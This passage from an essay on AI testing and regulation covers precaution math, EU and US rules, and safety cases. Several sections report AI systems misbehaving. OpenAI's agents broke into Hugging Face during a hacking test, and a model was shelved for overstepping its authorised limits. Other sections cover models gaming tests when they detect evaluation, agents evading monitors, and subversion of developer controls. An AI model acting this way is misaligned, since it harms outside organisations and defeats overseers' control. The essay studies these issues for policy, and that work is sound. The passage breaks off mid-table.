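Safeguards also work only where the company has switched them on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report, which also downgraded a verdict from February. A test of the public version would probably not have revealed the gap, because the contractors accessed the models another way.

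Monitoring can provide evidence that no test does. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This suggests that people with relevant training ask AI models for help with dangerous work, but it doesn't show what the scientists intended or how much Claude helped them.

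### A simple rule for precautions

Whether a company says it "cannot rule out" a danger depends on the evidence and on how much risk the company will accept. Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so the company must have in mind, even if only vaguely, a probability below which it would stop worrying.

Decision theory offers a simple way to choose that probability. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the model is dangerous. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, the precaution prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*. It is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

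If the precaution costs one-fiftieth of the loss it would prevent, the company should take it when the chance of danger is above 2%. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the chance of danger after a pass was 9.5% with the weaker test and 1.3% with the stronger one. The company should therefore take the precaution after a pass on the weaker test but not on the stronger one.

The weaker test is useless for this decision because the company would take the precaution whatever the result. The 20% chance of danger before testing already justified the precaution, and a pass only lowers it to 9.5%, which is still high enough to justify it.

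The stronger test can save money. If each precaution costs one unit, protecting all 1,000 systems in the example would cost 1,000 units. With the stronger test, the company would spend 230 units to protect only the 230 systems the test flagged, and it would release 10 dangerous systems without protection, for a loss of 500. The total is 730 instead of 1,000, but protecting every system would have prevented the 500 in harm. Someone who thinks a company has no right to trade other people's safety for its own savings would reject the rule for this reason.

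The answer also changes easily with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cutoff | After the weaker test (9.5%) | After the stronger test (1.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | Take the precaution | Don't |
| The precaution costs half as much | 1% | Take it | Take it |
| The precaution prevents only a fifth of the loss | 10% | Don't | Don't |
| The company counts only a tenth of the loss, because others bear the rest | 20% | Don't | Don't |

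The last row is a reason not to leave such decisions entirely to companies. A company pays for its own safeguards, but most of the people a biological attack would harm are not its customers or shareholders. Two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions because one gives more weight to those people.

The second row shows that a company can resolve some of its uncertainty by making precautions less disruptive instead of making tests better. The main drawback of Fable 5's classifiers was that they blocked legitimate biologists. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad at launch so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring fields such as virology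 and toxicology. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. If that is true, the classifiers became less disruptive without becoming weaker, so they are worth using at a lower probability of danger.

The rule has other limits. Its probabilities are only as accurate as the starting estimate and the figure used for the test's sensitivity, and companies rarely publish either. Nobody can reliably estimate the loss from a pandemic that has not happened, and doubling the estimated loss halves the cutoff. The rule also treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths, while many people would give up more to avoid the catastrophe. Finally, it allows only a single choice between acting and not acting, but a company can also delay, run another test or release a model to a few vetted users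 first.

The rule still helps people find why they disagree. If one person wants safeguards and another does not, they can check whether they differ on the chance of danger, the size of the loss or the cost of the safeguards. A better test would help only if they differ on the chance of danger.

### When tests did change the decision

Tests of hacking ability can give clearer answers than tests for biological weapons, because testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment. OpenAI went from doubt to a definite verdict on GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach "Critical", the cyber threshold above High, Reuters reported. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path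 to Astra*.

OpenAI still released the model, but the rating affected who could use which abilities. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only seven months earlier, OpenAI had treated a model as High in this area for the first time, as a precaution.

Tests were probably not the only influence. In July, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This gave OpenAI evidence from a real intrusion as well as from simulated ones.

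OpenAI went further in its next decision. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI can keep a dangerous ability from most users by blocking certain topics, but that offers little protection against a model with a propensity to overstep its instructions during ordinary work. This may be why OpenAI withheld the whole model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in November.

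The shelved release is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a powerful company from releasing a product, at least for a while. But outsiders have not seen the tests, so they can't tell how bad the result was or whether a slightly better one would have been enough.

Companies can also slow down without a bad test result. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he said no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to better protect its models' weights and to raise its standards for how models should behave. It moved dozens of employees from building new models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied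 with its progress by January.

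## What do laws demand that tests cannot yet supply?

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the capability thresholds for their own models and can rewrite them. A law binds every company it covers and is much slower to change. Lawmakers therefore risk locking in a bad test, or leaving a danger unregulated while they wait for a good test.

Rules can require a result, a process or disclosure. A limit on lead in drinking water requires a result, and it works because laboratories can measure lead accurately. No test measures with similar accuracy how much an AI model would help someone make a weapon. Most AI rules therefore require companies to follow a process, such as testing a model and dealing with any risks they find, or to disclose what they know. A company can comply with these rules while using a weak test.

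### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

A law that requires extra tests for dangerous models first has to define which models those are. The EU's AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If this number exceeds 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

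A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens it would need 9.6 × 10^24 and fall just under, though few people would expect a model to become dangerous between those two amounts of data.

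Training compute is attractive because people can count it. A test score depends on prompts, tools and how testers treat refusals, so a company and a regulator could argue about it for months. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before there is a model to test. A model also can't lower its training compute by deliberately doing badly on tests. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so compute gives some indication of capability.

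But the link between training compute and ability is weakening. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. The Act's compute total includes further training before release but not computing power used when the model is in use. When AISI allowed models more tokens, its estimate of the length of task they could handle rose about sevenfold, although their training compute hadn't changed.

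Better training methods also weaken the link between computing and capability. If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about a ninth of the computing. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. As computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford to cross the threshold, it would also cover more models that are far behind the best ones.

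The number determines which developers have extra duties, not which models they can sell, so these errors are less serious than they could be. A false alarm means some extra testing and paperwork for the developer. A miss is worse, because a dangerous model could go without the required tests unless the Commission noticed it. The Commission can change the number as technology changes, which should help. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses 10^26, ten times the EU's figure, and neither number is a point at which models are known to become more dangerous.

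### What the EU requires

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, run adversarial tests (red-teaming), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from these duties.

The Act requires evaluations that follow standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art. Because it doesn't name a benchmark or a passing score, the requirement can become stricter as tests improve, without a new law. But for some risks, experts have not agreed on a standard protocol, so a developer can't be sure what would satisfy the Act.

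A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the law, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI systems; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must set their own standard for acceptable risk and justify it, which is the closest the EU comes to requiring a result.

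The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's powers include demanding information, gaining access to models, ordering corrections and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

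The Commission can run its own evaluation of a model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access it can ask for:

- It can request the model's weights and source code, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.
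- It can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them.
- It can appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.
- In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market.

Even the temporary ban requires both an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. The Commission might have to argue, for example, that a developer's evaluations were not state of the art, which is hard when experts disagree about what makes a good evaluation.

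The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, and reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they haven't tested enough.

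Virkkunen thinks the EU has adequate tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. It is less certain that the EU has enough people to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

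### Do existing benchmarks cover the EU's list of risks?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the Code's list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that could contribute to systemic risk. They chose five benchmarks that seemed likely to touch on the list from those that five leading developers reported in public documents. They added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark did better. The six benchmarks together contained 194,955 questions.

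Researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand, marking which of the 22 categories each one tested. A question could count towards several categories. The team then compared three AI models' labels with the human ones and used the model that agreed best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. Its agreement scores were 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

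| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or modifying its own implementation | 0 |
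| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The large numbers overstate how well the tests cover these topics. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues also found 9,502 questions on processing images, sound and other media, but the vast majority only described such material in words.

The zeros show that a developer can't meet the Code's requirements with these six benchmarks alone, which is the paper's main conclusion. The paper also suggests that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, but its data don't support that. It left out programming benchmarks, and also SecureBio's biology tests, although its survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. It acknowledges that companies commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

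Specialised tests related to all three missing capabilities already existed when the paper appeared in August 2025. AISI's RepliBench covered skills a model would need to copy itself. METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research, and SHADE-Arena tested whether an agent could complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. METR has since added harder, more open-ended research tasks and assessed how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic.

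Measurement of AI research ability has improved, though METR's estimates still have wide ranges. The ability to evade oversight is harder to test, because a system that has it may also hide it from testers. A law that lists both capabilities together can make them look equally measurable.

### The American approach

The US government chose to identify dangerous models by testing them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, requires agencies to create a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise mandatory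 licensing of new models.

Unlike training compute, this approach measures an ability that people fear, but it covers only hacking. Thirty days may be enough for automated hacking tests, but it is too short for a study like the laboratory trial of novices. That trial's 39 sessions would take almost eight weeks at one each weekday.

The tests are also secret. The Next Web reports that the government has classified the benchmarks and thresholds and hasn't published the rest of the framework, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models on the tests, and for attackers to learn from them. But it prevents outside researchers from checking how many dangerous models the tests would miss. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) also describes a worry that a few dominant companies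 are helping to shape rules that could strengthen their position.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with developers to test models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as participants.

In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems get fixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't create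 a common auditor or specify a testing method, so an auditor could correctly report that a company's monitoring works as intended even if nobody had tested for the most serious danger.

Some states have passed binding laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors addresses the problem that a company can choose its own auditor and the public may know little about who that is.

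| Rule | What it mainly requires | Does it set a safety result that a model must achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Process, with disclosure to the regulator | No; Code signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Disclosure, through voluntary access for testing | No; the secret threshold only decides which models it covers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Process, on a voluntary basis | No |
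| Illinois audits | Process | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | No |
| California's auditor registry | Disclosure about auditors | No |

None of these rules sets a score that a model must reach on a particular test before the public can use it. This is sensible, given the state of the tests. However, complying with all the rules does not show that a company's model is safe.

### Developers know more than regulators

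AI developers have the strongest models months before anyone else. They know how those models behaved in training, which tests gave worrying results and what staff thought of the models. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a relationship knows much more than the other. Developers, who know more here, also earn money from releasing the models.

Outside experts depend on what a company agrees to show them. METR needed Anthropic's unpublished data to assess the company's progress, and outsiders never saw the test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

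The EU's new powers to demand access could reduce this advantage considerably, but a regulator with access to a model may still not know how to get its best performance. With the weights but not the right setup, it could badly underestimate the model's abilities, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. The Commission's right to request everything employees can use is therefore important, as is having staff who know what to request.

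Companies can also exaggerate danger. Virkkunen has suggested that some of their warnings may be marketing, since a model that sounds frightening also sounds impressive. An established company might support expensive safety rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. Without its own evidence, a regulator can't easily tell whether a company's warning, or its assurance that a model is safe, is honest or self-interested.

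### The case for waiting

People who want to wait point out that legislation is slow and benchmarks become outdated quickly. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, 26 months later. The FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark lasted only 14 months. A law that named such a benchmark could have become useless before anyone enforced it.

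Naming a specific test in a law might also do harm. Developers would have a strong reason to train their models to pass it, and a company could cite a passing result as proof of safety long after researchers had found flaws in the test. When OpenAI found flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, it could withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

The EU set a deadline for some of its AI rules before anyone had finished the standards companies needed to meet it, and has had to delay them. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. According to Lawfare, the Commission proposed a delay that depended on whether technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives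 the new dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

### The case for acting early

The same delay also leaves the people these systems affect without the planned protections for at least another 16 months. The lack of a good test postponed those protections, even though lawmakers did not choose a bad one.

Supporters of early rules also doubt that waiting will produce firm evidence about the newest models, because people may be using a model's successors by the time researchers know whether it was dangerous. Stronger models were already available when the results of the laboratory trial of novices appeared. If time horizons double every four months, the models in a year-long study will have horizons one-eighth as long as those of the newest models when it ends.

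Some evidence also exists only because people have been harmed. A government that waits for a record of serious incidents before acting exposes the public to risk, usually without their consent, while that evidence accumulates.

### How both sides use the same weak evidence

Opponents of early rules can truthfully say that the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI, and supporters that it was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit and that the models it used are out of date.

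They disagree mainly about who has to prove what. If a government must show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, the trial gives it no grounds to act. If a developer must show that its model is safe, the trial doesn't show that either. The weaker the evidence, the more the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof under the law, and testing can't settle who should bear it.

*Bench-2-CoP* can likewise support both sides. The absence of questions about evading oversight in common benchmarks is a reason to be careful with systems that nobody has checked for it, but also a reason not to demand proof of compliance that those benchmarks can't provide.

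Lawmakers should consider how easily a mistake can be undone. Nobody can undo a pandemic, whereas a government can repeal a bad reporting rule, though the companies that benefit from it may resist. This favours early action against the worst dangers, but not every early rule, because a legally required benchmark score could give false reassurance about those dangers. The weakness of today's tests is a strong argument against writing scores into law, but a much weaker one against making companies test their models and report what they find.

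### Rules that produce evidence

Some rules, such as the EU's requirement to report serious incidents and its powers to inspect models, are useful mainly because they produce information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These could reveal problems that a developer has missed or kept quiet about.

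Such rules should appeal both to people who expect the evidence to show that AI is fairly safe and to people who expect the opposite, since both should want to collect that evidence. The rules can also be useful before anyone has a perfect test, because a record of which tests a company ran, and with what budget and tools, would let researchers reassess the results later.

They still have drawbacks. Giving more people access to a model's weights creates more opportunities for theft. Incident reports can contain users' private conversations, and small developers may struggle with paperwork that a large company could handle easily.

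Evidence also has to arrive in time for someone to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If five developers each released six major models a year, and each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would need to run two or three evaluations at a time all year.

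A duty to report can discourage testing, because a company that never looks for a problem has nothing to report. The EU partly avoids this by requiring developers to test as well as report. But when a developer finds nothing, the AI Office has to judge whether the developer looked hard enough. To do that, it needs to know how likely the tests were to find a danger if there was one.

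## Would better measurement make AI safer?

A better test makes people safer only if someone would act differently because of its result. Take the earlier invented example, in which 200 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, a precaution costs one unit per system and each unprotected dangerous system causes a loss of 50 units. The value of a perfect test depends on what the company would do without it:

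| What the company does | Total loss without the test | Total loss with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Protects every system unless a test clears it | 1,000 units, all of it the cost of precautions | 200 units, all of it the cost of precautions |
| Protects no system unless a test flags it | 10,000 units of harm | 200 units, all of it the cost of precautions |
| Protects no system whatever the tests show | 10,000 units of harm | 10,000 units of harm |

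The test saves the first company money, prevents enormous harm at the second and changes nothing at the third. People who disagree about the value of better tests often disagree about which of these companies AI developers most resemble.

### Building a science of evaluation

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that AI testing should mature as the testing of medicines and cars did. Drug regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale, then keep collecting reports of side effects. In the United States, such reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

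Weidinger and colleagues want testers to use what people learn after one AI system's release to improve the tests run before the next. For instance, monitoring might show that users often misunderstand and misapply a model's code even though it works. Testers could then check how readable the code is as well as whether it runs.

They also expect that ideas about what to measure will change. The car industry at first focused on drivers' mistakes, and the remedies were lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, attention moved to "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash. In Europe, the term later covered pedestrians and cyclists too.

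Better measurement costs money. Running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies waived their charges. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. Apollo Research wants funders to pay for building safety tests as well as running them, because running a test is often only about a tenth of the work. It also wants the funding to start early, since a company facing a release decision will use whatever tests exist at the time.

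*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on an OECD website that gives its authors' own views, focuses on how to organise testing. It proposes that countries share standard tests but adapt them to local languages and uses. Standard tests could save companies from repeating similar work in every country. A company that builds a product on someone else's model would run its own tests, and qualified examiners would assess the results, using methods partly borrowed from financial services. The roadmap doesn't cover what should happen when a model fails.

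The history of car safety suggests that enforcement matters as well as measurement. Weidinger and colleagues cite a US government estimate that car safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. They also report that the campaigner Ralph Nader credited much of the earlier success to enforcement, which had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. Without enforcement, defective cars could have stayed on the road even after tests identified them.

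AI systems are also harder to test than cars. People use them for purposes nobody specified, the same input can produce different outputs, and a user's relationship with a chatbot can change over months. A science based on experience should work best for common harms, such as bad medical advice, which provide many cases to study. Researchers will have much less evidence about a feared catastrophe that has never happened.

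### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people know they will be judged by it, because they start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in Issues in Science and Technology that this effect, now called Goodhart's law, is unusually strong in AI tests.

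The risk that an AI model will behave differently when it is being tested has been compared to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do something similar on purpose, but a model might also learn to do it without anyone intending it.

A measure can lose its value even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer runs a safety test on 100 equally safe versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will typically be about 7.5 points above the average. If the developer releases the top-scoring version and publishes its score, it will look safer than the others without being any safer. Testing it again on new questions would remove most of this false advantage.

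Gasser and colleagues go too far in claiming that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. Taking a test doesn't normally change a model's weights. For the model to adapt, developers have to train it on similar tasks or use the scores to choose between versions, and they can keep some tests out of both processes.

Their remedies are still sensible. They want regulators to use several competing measures instead of one combined score. For hiring software, one measure might be how well it identifies suitable candidates, and another might be whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates. They also want every major set of tests to have an expiry date, after which it would be invalid unless someone had shown that it still worked. Independent reviewers would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or that rise without improvement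 in real use.

These remedies can also become less effective. If a dangerous model had a 20% chance of passing each of three tests, and the results were independent, its chance of passing all three would be only 0.8%. But if it passed by recognising that it was being tested, it could do the same on all three, and its chance of passing them all could be close to 20%. Using several tests therefore helps most when they rely on different kinds of evidence, such as answers to questions, records of real use and measurements inside the model.

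Expiry dates also have to match how quickly tests stop being useful. FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated after 14 months, so a three-year expiry date would have kept it in force for another 22 months. A very short expiry period could leave regulators without a valid test while they waited for a replacement. Companies may also learn what the reviewers look for.

Their proposals therefore don't escape Goodhart's law, but they could slow the decay and help people notice it sooner. The Hubble Space Telescope shows why noticing early matters. Its mirror was the wrong shape by about two thousandths of a millimetre, but it passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated. Nobody made an effective independent check, which could have found the error before launch.

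### Could measurement do harm?

Benchmarks can speed up the progress they measure. Weidinger and colleagues credit them with getting AI researchers to pursue shared goals. A developer that can measure an ability precisely can also improve it more easily, so a hard public test of hacking or AI research might help companies build the systems that the test's makers worry about.

Frightening results can also serve as advertising. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht worries that this publicity could encourage the development of unsafe models.

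It is unclear how much any single test speeds up progress, since large developers have their own private tests and strong commercial reasons to improve their models. Faster progress is a more serious concern with public tests that come with thousands of practice tasks than with a small private test that a developer uses once before release. Keeping tests of dangerous capabilities private reduces this risk but also reduces outside scrutiny.

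A test can also cause harm directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that some of the 2026 intrusions began in cybersecurity tests. Testers can reduce this danger by properly isolating the test environment, so the danger is a better reason to test carefully than to avoid testing.

### Results that nobody has to act on

Leicht considers trustworthy tests essential to good AI policy but thinks the politics around them could make them useless. In his view, each new model arrives with alarming test results, the company releases it anyway and nothing terrible happens. People get used to this, and when a result does call for a halt, opponents of halting can point to all the earlier warnings that weren't followed by disaster.

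He thinks that if testers' results show serious danger now, they should be demanding that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, he thinks presenting them as alarming damages the testers' credibility. He believed this second case applied to the models of the time.

The incentives favour alarming results. A report that a model *can* deceive its users makes a good headline whether it does so 1% or 50% of the time, so there is little reward for measuring the rate carefully. Readers who were already worried notice that the model deceived someone, while sceptics notice that the testers set up a situation that encouraged it.

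Funding adds to the suspicion, because some funders of testing organisations also pay for policy groups that campaign for more testing, which makes it easy for opponents to allege a conflict of interest. Leicht suggests that testing companies should stay out of policy and that someone else, such as a government institute, should commission their work. He also wants each set of results to lead to a clear recommendation, such as "don't release this at all", and a statement of whether the concern is about the current model or future ones.

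OpenAI's later decisions to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and strengthen the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra are a partial answer to his point. They show that test results can lead to action even when no law requires it.

But those decisions were voluntary, and a company under more pressure could make different ones. If testers made recommendations, as Leicht proposes, inaction would be more visible because the public could compare what testers advised with what the company did. Testers would also have to judge how much risk is acceptable.

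### Relying less on prediction

If tests can't reliably predict which models will cause harm, society could prepare to cope with many kinds of harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this resilience and argue that it should be central to AI policy. They prefer measures that help whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous.

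They also think that model developers are often in a poor position to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal. An email filter can check the sender and the links, and it protects people whether a human or an AI system wrote the message.

Resilience doesn't remove the need for measurement. Anthropic discovered that its Mythos model could find severe weaknesses in all the major web browsers and operating systems. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, it then started Project Glasswing, which gave several organisations access to the unreleased model so that they could secure their systems. This made other people's software more resilient, but Anthropic knew the work was urgent because it had measured what the model could do. Narayanan and Kapoor also support collecting better evidence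 about AI's risks and failures.

Resilience works best when harm grows slowly or people can repair it. A bank can refund a victim of fraud and block the next attempt. In a pandemic, responding after the harm begins could be far too slow. If infections doubled every five days and an effective response took 60 days, each early case would grow to 4,096 before the response was in place. Better vaccines, disease surveillance and protective equipment would shorten the delay or slow the spread, but they couldn't reverse the deaths that had already occurred.

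For such harms, society also needs ways to prevent the first event, and these may depend on knowing which models are dangerous. The case for resilience is strongest as a complement to testing, because resilience limits the damage when a test result is wrong. Testing matters most where the damage could not be repaired.

### Asking developers to prove safety

A regulator could also refuse to accept uncertainty as a reason for release. Nuclear plants and railways often need a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim might be that a model can't help a novice make a weapon. The evidence might be test results, and the argument explains why those results support the claim.

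A safety case requires the developer to show that a system is safe, so a weak test counts against release instead of in its favour. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers justify their assumptions would have a similar effect.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training its most advanced models. The proposal covers a period that tests before release can miss, because a model may already be working inside the company while it is still in training. Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI's models, will examine four claims that show what such a case might need to establish. As Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them, they are:

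- Training did not incentivize subversion, meaning secret attempts to defeat the developer's controls.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring has a one-in-two chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. A model that made three attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection. To show that a model has made no attempts, OpenAI therefore needs a positive control for its monitoring, such as a set of staged, harmless attempts.

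Lee and colleagues explain that a safety case for an aircraft can start from a detailed specification, which AI models lack. If another company runs the model, that company may also update it without telling the people who wrote the safety case.

Sometimes the developer can claim only that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues use the example of an AI system that assesses bids for government contracts. Comparing the system with human assessors may reveal little if nobody has measured how often the humans make mistakes.

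A safety case can show a reader exactly which evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it, but it can't make up for that missing evidence. One danger is that companies will write long, persuasive documents that few people can check. A demanding regulator might also find that no advanced model can meet its standard. People would disagree about whether that was a good reason to stop building such models or proof that the standard was unreasonable.

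### Putting independent evaluators inside companies

Someone other than the developer has to check these arguments. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how a company operates, for example whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model.

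The investigation of that incident supports the case for deeper access. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received more complete records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their findings on incomplete evidence.

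Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access in October. Under the terms that CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The terms differ considerably:

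| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
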